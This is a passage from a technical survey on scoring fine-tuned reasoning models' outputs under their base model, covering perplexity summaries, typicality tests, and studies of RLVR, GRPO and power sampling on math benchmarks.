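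Exact matching will miss restatements that reword the question, and a looser rule may remove some of the reasoning. Restating the question may also be part of what a model learns in training. When Hao and colleagues inserted restatements into failed traces, accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points for two reasoning models but did not improve for a base model without reasoning training. Reporting a separate score for the copied spans is therefore better than discarding them.

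Another check is to compare tuned and base responses to the same prompt that have about the same number of tokens. If too few responses overlap in length, the experimenter can fit the relationship between the score and the logarithm of length, as Mallappa did, and compare the residuals. Either method helps correct for the advantage that later tokens get from their context, but not for copying, because two 800-token responses can contain very different amounts of copied text. Cutting every response to its first 500 tokens could make the copying problem worse, since a 219-token restatement at the start would make up 44% of the scored text.

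### Other ways to summarise the scores

The table shows seven summaries for the dilution and padding examples, calculated as if every token in the 200-token response had the average probability and the copied tokens formed one block at the end. For the log-ratio, the tuned model gives the rare token a probability of 0.5 and, in the padding example, gives each of the 200 original tokens a log-probability 0.5 nats higher than the base model does. Its other probabilities match the base model's.

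| Summary | 1,000 tokens at 0.9 | Same, with one token at one in a million | 200 tokens at 0.7 nats | Same, plus 200 copied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood (nats) | −105.4 | −119.1 | −140 | −142 |
| Perplexity (from the mean) | 1.111 | 1.126 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| Total divided by the square root of length | −3.3 | −3.8 | −9.9 | −7.1 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
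| Share of tokens below 1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest perplexity in any 50-token window | 1.11 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Total log-ratio (nats) | 0 | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |

**Length-penalised scores.** The third row is an example of a compromise from machine translation. A translation system searches for the sentence with the best score, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explains that an unadjusted search favours short sentences because every extra token lowers the total. Leaving out constants, Google's system divided the total by nᵅ, where n is the length and α is adjustable; α = 0 gives the total and α = 1 gives the mean. Together with a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated, this raised the system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) credits Google's researchers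 with the exponent and earlier work with plain division by length.

Translation developers can pick the α that gives the best translations, but base-model scoring has no similar target, so any choice is rather arbitrary. Even a weak penalty fails the padding test, because any α above about 0.02 gives the padded response the better score.

A bounded word reward does better on this example. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes this method, which adds a fixed reward for each word up to an expected length. With a reward of 0.7 nats per token and an expected length of 200, the original response scores 0 and the padded one scores −2. Translation systems can estimate the expected length from the source sentence, but it is much harder to estimate the length of a solution from a mathematics problem. Using the base model's usual length instead would penalize every longer response, however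 ordinary its content.

**Lowest token and share below a threshold.** The lowest token probability shows the rare token and is unaffected by padding. It may also come from a typo, an unusual name or an unexpected line break, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. Counting the tokens below a threshold such as 1% is less sensitive to one odd token, but a probability of 0.9% counts the same as one in a billion. If the experimenter reports the count as a share of all tokens, padding dilutes it just as it dilutes the mean.

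**Sliding windows.** The experimenter can average the negative log-probabilities over every run of, for example, 50 tokens and take the highest average. This picks out a sustained passage to which the base model assigns low probability. A single rare token affects this score less than it affects the minimum token log-probability, and it would have almost no effect in a window of 2,000 tokens.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used windows to choose among solutions. They argued that an average over the whole trace can hide a breakdown at one step. They measured confidence, meaning how concentrated the model's own predictions were, over windows that were typically 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long. On problems from HMMT, a student math competition, one 8-billion-parameter model reached 69.6% accuracy by majority vote among 512 solutions. Weighting the votes by mean confidence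 gave 69.9%. Keeping only the best tenth of solutions, judged by their least confident windows, gave 79.5%. When they kept 90% of the solutions instead, the window score did no better than the mean, so much of the gain may have come from stricter filtering. For a larger model on another competition, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 82.9%.

Mallappa's results cast more doubt on window scores. She sampled 8,000 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested how well various scores separated correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem.

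| Score | AUC on MATH-500 | AUC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in any 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter solutions ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The last row is indistinguishable from chance. Confidence drifts slowly over a solution, so longer solutions are likely to have a lower worst window. When Mallappa removed the drift by shuffling the tokens within each solution, most of this effect disappeared. Her study covers one small model, and its confidence measure uses the 20 most probable tokens, not the probability of the chosen one. Still, base-model scores that drift similarly would have the same problem. Extreme values tend to make long responses look stranger, although repetition and accumulated context make their mean scores look more ordinary.

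The second tendency isn't universal. On GSM8K, longer solutions had lower mean confidence, so researchers should measure the effect of length in their own data before correcting for it.

**Step-level scores.** Just and colleagues split each response into reasoning steps and score each step given only the prompt and a few preceding steps. They then average over the steps, so a long step counts no more than a short one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on data selected this way reached an average accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 63.2% for data selected by the ordinary mean and 65.1% for randomly selected data.

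The method is less suitable for testing what a base model could produce, for two reasons. The prompt remains in the context, so copying from the question still lowers the score very little. The base model also never scores the response as a whole, so the step scores don't add up to the response's log-likelihood, and a step that depends on a much earlier result may look improbable only because that result is outside the window.

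**Total log-ratio.** Padding a response with text that both models predict equally well doesn't change its total log-ratio, and a token that only the tuned model expects counts in full. The total also puts an upper bound on the response's probability under the base model. The tuned model's log-probability can't exceed zero, so a total log-ratio of 13.1 nats means the base model's probability for the response is at most about one in 500,000.

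The log-ratio will miss a response that is improbable under both models. It also accumulates with length, since a difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 80 nats over 4,000 tokens. A few large differences could give the same total. Distinguishing these cases requires token-level evidence, such as each token's rank in the base model's predictions or the divergence between the two models' predictions.

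### Scoring the answer or the full text

A summary score also depends on which tokens it includes. Wu and colleagues calculated perplexity over reasoning tokens only, while other studies score the whole response or just the final answer.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that the direction in which perplexity changes can depend on whether it is computed over the answer or the full text. They measured perplexity in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, and after 50, 100 and 150 steps of it. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answer fell while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models that went through similar training. Yan and colleagues conclude that training helped the Qwen model retrieve answers it had memorised during pretraining but made it worse at modelling the text of the prompts.

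In that experiment, each checkpoint scored a target answer itself, so the scoring model changed during training. Only the step 0 measurement comes from the base model. The fall in answer perplexity shows that the tuned model assigned those answers higher probability than the base model did, but it can't show how probable the tuned model's own responses are under the base model.

For base-scored responses, the total splits neatly into two parts:

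log P(reasoning, answer | question) = log P(reasoning | question) + log P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose the reasoning has 990 tokens averaging 0.3 nats and the answer has 10 tokens averaging 0.01. The perplexity is 1.35 for the reasoning, 1.01 for the answer and 1.35 for the whole response. The answer barely affects the whole response's perplexity because it is only 1% of the tokens. The answer's perplexity is low because the reasoning has usually stated the answer already. Scoring the answer directly after the question, without the reasoning, tests whether the base model has memorised the answer, but not whether it could have produced the reasoning.

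### Which summaries to report together

For each response, a study should report the number of tokens, the total log-likelihood, and the perplexity with and without copied spans. The total log-ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of the response. The least likely short window, or the number of tokens with probability below 1%, can help identify unlikely passages that are averaged out in the mean. The study should also report separate figures for the reasoning and the final answer. Mallappa recommends reporting length as a baseline for confidence scores, along with results after removing the effect of length, and this would suit base-model scores too.

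A study should also state how it averages over responses. Suppose one response has 4,000 tokens averaging 0.1 nats and another has 100 tokens averaging 1 nat. Pooling all the tokens gives a perplexity of 1.13, because nearly all of them come from the long response. Averaging the two per-token means before exponentiating gives 1.73, and averaging the two perplexities gives 1.91. Averaging the per-token means is the best default because it gives each response equal weight and is less sensitive to extreme perplexities, but the study should also show the spread of scores across responses.

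## Comparing with the base model's own samples

Whether an output's perplexity under the base model is high or low depends on the prompt. A perplexity of 2 could be high for the continuation of a nursery rhyme, where few next words are plausible, but low for a short story, where many are.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this kind of variation with the branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. It is roughly the number of plausible tokens at each step. In the Llama models they tested, the base version's branching factor was often two to five times that of the chat version, and the branching factor usually fell as a response went on. A cut-off that suits one prompt, model or length may therefore be wrong for another, so the experimenter needs to know how the base model's own responses score under the same conditions.

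### Building the reference sample

For each prompt, the experimenter samples responses from the base model, using the same context as for scoring and the same decoding settings as for the tuned model, then scores them the same way as the tuned responses. Yang and colleagues used 50 sampled responses to estimate a branching factor, and 50 per prompt is a reasonable starting point here too.

The references should also be close in length to the tuned response, for example within 20%. If too few references are close enough, the experimenter can draw more samples. The study should report how many prompts had no reference of suitable length. If a tuned model writes 4,000 tokens where its base model never writes more than 800, fine-tuning has changed its behaviour in a way that a per-token score won't show.

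Some of the base model's samples won't attempt to answer the request, which can widen the range of reference scores. It is best to report how the tuned response compares with all the samples and, separately, with only those that attempt an answer.

The simplest comparison is to rank the tuned response among the references by perplexity. If the tuned response and 50 references all came from the same distribution, each of the 51 possible ranks would be equally likely, so the tuned response would have the highest perplexity about 2% of the time and the lowest about 2% of the time. Either extreme suggests that the tuned model writes differently from the base model, though this is less obvious when the tuned response has the lowest perplexity.

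### Why a response can be too probable

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences.

| Tails in 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many tails | Perplexity per flip |
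|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁷ | 3.4% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 13.2% | 1.38 |
| 15 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% | 1.54 |

In 100 flips, the coin gives between 5 and 15 tails about 94% of the time, which corresponds to a perplexity between 1.24 and 1.54. If fine-tuning produced a model that always wrote 100 heads, its perplexity would be 1.11. A researcher who checked only that this was no higher than the base coin's perplexity would conclude that nothing had changed.

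A short response can have the lowest possible perplexity and still be quite ordinary. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a 35% chance of landing heads on all ten flips. For something like a one-sentence refusal, the total probability is more informative than the rank among the base model's samples.

Language models also seldom produce some of their most probable outputs. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) cites a machine translation experiment in which the most probable output was usually the empty string.

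A tuned model can score too low even when its responses vary. Suppose fine-tuning changes the coin's probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.95. The perplexity of its sequences under the original coin will average about 1.24. If fine-tuning instead lowers the probability of heads to 0.85, the perplexity will average about 1.54. The first change gives the lower perplexity but moves the coin slightly further from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.017 nats per flip compared with 0.012 for the second.

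This follows from the earlier identity for base-scored likelihood. The tuned average is the tuned model's entropy plus the KL divergence, and the reference average is just the base model's entropy, so

tuned average − reference average = KL divergence − (base entropy − tuned entropy)

The tuned responses score above the reference average whenever the entropy lost in fine-tuning is larger than the KL divergence. At 0.95, the coin loses 0.127 nats of entropy per flip and has a KL divergence of 0.017, so its average log-likelihood rises by 0.110. The averages can be equal even when the models differ, because the entropy loss and the KL divergence can cancel.

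### The typical set and equipartition

The ordinary sequences in the coin example make up its typical set. Meister and colleagues give the standard definition. For a process with entropy rate H, the typical set at length T contains every sequence y for which

|−(1/T) log P(y) − H| < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The absolute value means that a sequence can fall outside the set by being too probable as well as by being too improbable.

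By the asymptotic equipartition property, this set holds more than 1 − ε of the total probability when T is large enough. It contains roughly e^(TH) sequences, each with probability roughly e^(−TH). For 100 flips of the coin, that is about 10¹⁴ of the 10³⁰ possible sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that ordinary sampling almost always produces typical text, even though some individual texts outside the typical set are more probable.

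The classical result assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the next token depends on the preceding tokens but not on their position in the text. In an ergodic process, one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole process. Meister and colleagues argue that a language model that ends its responses can't be ergodic, because it can't produce any other token after the end-of-string token. They propose a stricter notion, local typicality, which requires each token's negative log-probability to be close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point.

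Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, avoid both assumptions by replacing the fixed entropy rate with a quantity that depends on the text. They prove that the log-perplexity of a long text sampled from a model converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. The entropy of a prediction is the average negative log-probability of tokens sampled from it. The token actually sampled may have a higher or lower value, but the difference averages zero whatever text came before, so the differences largely cancel over a long text. The proof requires only that nonzero token probabilities stay above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

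They tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens at each step and generating up to 10,240 tokens with Llama. In their examples, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even when the text was repetitive or ungrammatical. They then used Llama to score text from other sources.

| Text scored by Llama 3.1 8B | Log-perplexity compared with the average entropy |
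|---|---|
| Llama's own samples | Within two standard deviations |
| An article from *Harper's Magazine* | Several standard deviations above |
| Text written by OpenAI's o1 Pro | Several standard deviations above |
| Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* | Several standard deviations below |

Llama had evidently memorised the two classics. Its predictions along the *Alice* excerpt had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits, and the average surprisal of the actual words was even lower. Mudireddy and colleagues still estimate that a random sample would depart from the excerpt after only about 100 tokens. Like the all-heads sequence, the excerpt is very unlikely to appear in full even though each word is extremely probable.

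These are a few selected examples, and the theorem only covers text that the model itself sampled, so it doesn't rule out text from another source landing in the same range. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) shows that when one model scores another's text, the log-perplexity concentrates around the average cross-entropy between the two. Cross-entropy here is the expected negative log-probability that the scoring model assigns to the writing model's next token. To test whether a given model wrote a text, the paper measures the absolute gap between the text's log-perplexity under that model and the model's average entropy along the text. The test's error rates fall exponentially with the text's length, provided the true writer differs enough from the model being tested.

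### Using the entropy gap alongside the reference sample

The experimenter can also measure this gap without a reference sample. The base model produces a full distribution for each token while scoring a tuned response, so the experimenter can average the entropies of these distributions and subtract that average from the response's mean negative log-probability. For a response of 100 heads, the mean negative log-probability is 0.105 nats and the average entropy is 0.325 nats. The gap of −0.220 nats is 3.3 standard deviations below zero.

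The entropy gap is much less sensitive to padding than perplexity is, because the base model's predictions for copied tokens also have low entropy.

However, the gap can miss an unlikely token early in a response. The entropy is measured along the tuned model's response, and one rare token barely changes the mean of a long response. If the response opens with a one-in-a-million token and then continues exactly as the base model would, the gap will look normal even though the base model would almost never have started that way.

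Mudireddy and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a model's own text deviates from its average entropy by a given amount. The bound always holds, but it is loose. At 3.3 standard deviations it allows a frequency of up to 9%, while the true probability of 100 heads is 0.003%. Measuring the gap in the reference sample gives a more useful threshold.

### When one prompt has several kinds of response

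The base model can respond to a single prompt with quite different kinds of text. Suppose 30% of its responses are short, formulaic answers that score 0.3 nats per token, and 70% are rambling discussions that score 1.4. The average is 1.07, but almost no response scores close to that. A tuned response at 1.07 would match the average and rank near the middle, yet it would resemble neither kind of base model response.

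A histogram of the reference scores shows whether this is happening. If the scores form two clear groups, the experimenter can sort the responses by type and compare each tuned response with references of the same type. How often each type occurs is then a separate result, and possibly the more important one.

Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor dropped quickly when they started its response with a short prefix in the style of a chat model. They suggest that fine-tuning steers the model towards predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. If so, many tuned responses should look like the easier references, and fine-tuning should mainly change how often each kind of response occurs.

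### How image models exposed the problem

Image researchers had already found that likelihood can be misleading. They hoped to recognise unfamiliar images by training a model on one dataset and flagging any new image with a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of a house-number photograph was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

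| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Besides Glow, the result appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one piece at a time, much as a language model predicts text. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to the house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as especially likely when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. The parallel for text would be a tuned model that writes in a plainer, more regular style than its base model.

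Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as the explanation in a second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers high likelihood but never generated anything resembling one. They noted that earlier detection methods used one-sided thresholds, which ignored inputs with abnormally high likelihood. They also acknowledged that another group had considered typicality and concluded that it was not crucial.

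Their alternative was a two-sided test on batches of images. They took the average negative log-likelihood of a batch, subtracted the model's estimated entropy, and flagged the batch if the absolute difference exceeded a threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and used the 99th percentile of the differences.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Flagged in batches of 2 | Flagged in batches of 10 | Flagged in batches of 25 |
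|---|---|---|---|
| Glow: clothing, then digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow: CIFAR-10, then house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow: ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN: clothing, then letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the two sets of likelihoods overlapped almost perfectly, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. The same problem occurred for Glow with photographs of faces and the CIFAR datasets. The test can also be expected to miss a new source whose typical set lies inside the model's own. With a model trained on CIFAR-10 and images from the broader CIFAR-100, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the datasets.

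The test can miss a similar difference in the coin example. If a tuned model always wrote ten tails followed by ninety heads, its perplexity would be 1.38, exactly the base coin's usual value, yet the base coin would produce that sequence only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. A score inside the reference range means the test found no difference in average probability, but the two models may still write very different things.

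### Testing both sides, prompt by prompt

For a language model, the two-sided test should run separately on each prompt. Suppose the base model's responses score 0.2 to 0.4 nats per token on an arithmetic problem and 1.0 to 1.4 on a request for advice, and the tuned model's responses score 0.7 on both. The tuned responses are too improbable on the first prompt and too probable on the second. Pooling the prompts would hide both differences, because 0.7 is close to the overall average.

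In practice, one tuned response per prompt can be ranked by its probability under the base model against 50 reference samples from the base model for the same prompt. Over 200 prompts, chance would make about four tuned responses more probable than all their references and about four less probable than all of them. If 60 were more probable and five less probable, the tuned model would clearly be favouring text that is more probable than the base model's usual output. The same preference could explain the low perplexities that Yue and colleagues report for RLVR responses.

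Individual ranks can miss a change in how often the model gives each kind of response. In the earlier example, a tuned model that always gave the formulaic answer would score 0.3 nats every time, which is well within the base model's range. A batch test would find the change by comparing the average score of 16 tuned responses to the prompt with the averages of many groups of 16 references. The chance that 16 independent base samples would all be formulaic is 0.3¹⁶, or about four in a billion.

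Running the whole procedure on fresh base samples is a useful check before testing the tuned model. About 4% of these samples should fall outside the range of 50 references. A much higher figure points to a mistake, such as using different contexts or decoding settings for the two sets.

The base model's samples are the right reference for testing whether the tuned model writes like the base model, but they may not represent the pretraining data well. In their image experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better results when they estimated the entropy from training images instead of the model's own samples, though their goal was to detect data unlike the training set. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), which also found likelihood a poor indicator of unfamiliar images, recommends comparing the likelihoods of a model's samples and its training data to detect a poor fit.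 Scoring human-written answers to the same prompts would provide a similar check for a language model.

### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

Language model perplexity has also been a poor detector of unfamiliar text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a summarisation model on BBC articles. They gave it text from other sources and tested whether the perplexity of its output could distinguish that text from BBC articles.

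| Source of the text | AUC using perplexity | AUC using internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Online forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Informal Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |

Perplexity worked fairly well when the text was very different from news. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles it did worse than chance, because the model's outputs tended to have lower perplexity there than on the BBC articles. One common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". For an English–French translation model, the results for perplexity ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets.

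The score in the last column averages the model's internal activations over the output and measures how far that average lies from the averages for the training summaries, relative to a broad background set. In translation, this kind of score also did much better than perplexity on most test sets, although on legal text it fell to 0.355.

Ren and colleagues changed the input, whereas base-model scoring keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model that writes the response, so their figures don't show how often base-model scoring will fail. Their work does suggest a useful additional check. The experimenter can run the tuned and reference responses through the base model, average its activations over each response, and see whether the averages for the tuned responses fall among those for the references. The two sets could differ clearly in their activations even if their perplexities cover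 the same range.

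## What perplexity studies of reasoning models found

Several studies have used a base model to score reasoning from RLVR models or other sources, mostly on mathematics problems. When they compared an RLVR model's responses with the base model's own, the base model tended to assign higher probability to the RLVR responses. The studies disagree about what these scores mean, and some of the most cited results come from very small samples.

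### Two competition problems

Yue and colleagues chose two problems at random from the 30 in the 2024 AIME competition. They collected 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version of it that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They also collected eight responses from OpenAI's o1, a much stronger reasoning model. When they scored the responses under Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexities of the GRPO-trained model's responses closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses, and that the GRPO-trained model's reasoning paths were therefore already in the base model's distribution.

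Two problems are too few to show how often this happens, even within one competition. Responses to the same problem also have a lot in common, so 32 responses to two problems are much less informative than 32 responses to different problems. The comparison also doesn't separate correct from incorrect responses, although the claim is about the reasoning that lets the RLVR model succeed.

The low perplexities could also come from a loss of entropy. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured the RLVR model's output entropy as 0.22 at temperature 0.6. They had to raise its temperature to 0.9, where its entropy was 0.47, to match the base model's entropy at 0.6. If the difference on AIME24 was also about 0.25 nats per token, the KL divergence between the two models could be nearly 250 nats on a 1,000-token response and still produce the reported pattern. This estimate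 is rough because the identity behind it holds for the models' unmodified distributions. Copying from the question could lower the perplexities further.

The o1 responses are not a very helpful comparison because they differ from Qwen's in wording as well as quality. They were also presumably finished solutions, since OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's full reasoning. A distilled model would have been a more useful control, because the pass@k results suggested that distillation does add new reasoning. If a distilled model's correct responses also had low perplexity under its base model, low perplexity could not be a reliable sign that the reasoning was already in the base model. High perplexity would have been harder to interpret, since distillation also changes a model's style.

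The perplexity test is a small part of the paper's case. The pass@k experiments cover mathematics, code and visual reasoning in several models, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of coding problems, an RLVR model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, but the RLVR model's 20 included one that the starting model had missed.

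Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check whether the models were just guessing. Each model had 25 GSM8K questions that it answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's questions and 23 of the RLVR model's.

This evidence doesn't depend on the perplexity test. It shows that the base model can solve most of the same problems, but not that it solves them in the same way. The perplexity test was meant to show that, but two problems are too few to do so.

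### High likelihoods on MATH-500

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made a similar comparison on all 500 problems in MATH-500. They scored responses by their average log-likelihood per token under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The responses came from the base model itself, a version trained with GRPO, and a method they call power sampling, which uses the base model without any further training.

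The GRPO responses were heavily concentrated at the highest likelihoods. The power-sampling responses were almost as likely but more spread out, and the base model's ordinary responses were generally less likely than either. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the responses averaged 671 tokens for GRPO, 679 for power sampling and 600 for the base model. This result agrees with the one from two AIME problems and is much better supported.

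In Karan and Du's likelihood comparison, the base model's responses were sampled from its unmodified distribution. Lowering the temperature would have made them more probable without any training. Karan and Du tested the accuracy of low-temperature sampling but left its responses out of the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference in likelihood is specific to GRPO.

Power sampling draws a whole response with probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power:

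P_power(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^α

Karan and Du found that raising the base model's response probabilities to the power α = 4 worked best for reasoning. At this setting, a response twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable as the other. Low-temperature sampling isn't equivalent, because it applies the same power to each token separately and ignores how probable the rest of the response can be.

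Suppose a response can begin with token A or token B. A has only one possible continuation, and the whole response has a probability of 0.4. B has three, and each of those whole responses has a probability of 0.2.

| Sampling method | Chance of starting with A | Chance of starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling with α = 4 | 84% | 16% |

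Low-temperature sampling favours B because B is the more probable token. Power sampling favours A because A leads to the most probable complete response.

Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then the algorithm picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The chance of keeping the new version depends on how likely each version is under the base model, corrected for how likely the rewriting procedure was to produce it. After ten attempts, the model moves on to the next block. For responses of typical length, the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

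### Likelihood as a substitute for reward

If RLVR mainly steers a model towards text that has high probability under its base model, power sampling should achieve similar accuracy. The table gives Karan and Du's results on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They trained their GRPO models only on mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
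|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

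On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain for one Qwen model and 86% for the other. Low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67% and 54%. Much of GRPO's gain on this benchmark could therefore be obtained from the base model by favoring responses to which it already assigned high probability. The Phi results are weaker evidence about RLVR, because GRPO barely improved that model even on mathematics.

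Power sampling's advantage over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 was smaller, at 3.0 to 7.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found similar-sized gains from sharpening on the same benchmark, but these did not carry over consistently to AIME.

The mathematics shows why the two methods can diverge. For RLVR with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, *SAGE* gives the distribution that perfect optimisation would reach:

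P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Power sampling can be written in the same form, because

P_base(y | x)^α = P_base(y | x) × exp((α − 1) log P_base(y | x))

This training would therefore reach that distribution if the reward were β(α − 1) times the response's log-likelihood under the base model, which uses no information about correctness.

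Suppose the base model gives a correct response a probability of 1% and an incorrect one 4%. The correctness reward with β = 0.1 makes the correct response about 5,500 times as probable as the incorrect one, while power sampling with α = 4 makes the incorrect response 256 times as probable as the correct one. Likelihood can stand in for reward only where the base model's more probable responses also tend to be correct. This was apparently true of many MATH-500 problems, but is less likely to be true of problems the base model usually gets wrong.

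The formula for ideal RLVR also suggests a better reference sample, the base model's own correct responses. In the formula, training removes incorrect responses and leaves the proportions among correct ones unchanged. If GRPO worked this way and ended up producing only correct responses, their likelihoods on each problem would match those of the base model's correct responses. Higher likelihoods would mean training had also narrowed the range of correct responses. Comparing GRPO's output with all of the base model's responses can't separate this narrowing from the removal of incorrect responses.

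Results from repeated sampling suggest that GRPO narrowed the range of responses. On MATH-500, power sampling had higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1. At large k, power sampling matched the base model, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off. The two methods therefore had quite different distributions of responses, despite similar accuracy on a single attempt.

GRPO's remaining advantage in single-attempt accuracy probably doesn't come from a stronger preference for high-likelihood outputs, because accuracy with power sampling changed little once α passed 2, and values above 4 gave no improvement. Karan and Du also caution that maximising likelihood isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

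### Perplexity over the course of training

In practice, RLVR favours responses that the model already tends to produce, because it can only reward what the model samples. If a type of correct response has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, it has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight samples. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so if all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

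Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked this tendency by measuring perplexity at successive points in training. Using a subset of MATH-500, they scored responses in both directions:

- **New responses under the base model.** The perplexity of each checkpoint's responses fell as training went on, so the model increasingly wrote text that the base model found probable.
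- **Original responses under the tuned model.** The perplexity of the base model's responses rose, including that of its correct responses.

Nguyen and colleagues also separated problems on which accuracy rose from those on which it fell. Correct solutions had low perplexity from the start on problems where accuracy rose, but started with high perplexity on problems where it fell. They conclude that RLVR reinforces the solution most probable under the base model, whether or not it is correct.

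The rise in the perplexity of the original responses is the clearer evidence that the two models diverged. The perplexity of new responses can fall because the tuned model has lower entropy, repeats itself more or writes longer answers. The original responses stay the same, so any change in their score must come from the model. Their average negative log-likelihood under the tuned model equals the base model's entropy, which is constant, plus the KL divergence measured over the base model's responses. A rise therefore shows that the tuned model assigns lower probability to some of the base model's responses, even as its own responses become more probable under the base model.

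The base model's correct responses had higher perplexity under the tuned model than its responses as a whole, which is surprising because the training rewards correctness. Nguyen and colleagues take this as further evidence that the tuned model collapses onto one solution per problem. The difference could also arise because some incorrect responses are long and repetitive, and such text has low perplexity under almost any model. Comparing correct and incorrect responses of similar length to the same problem would help settle the question.

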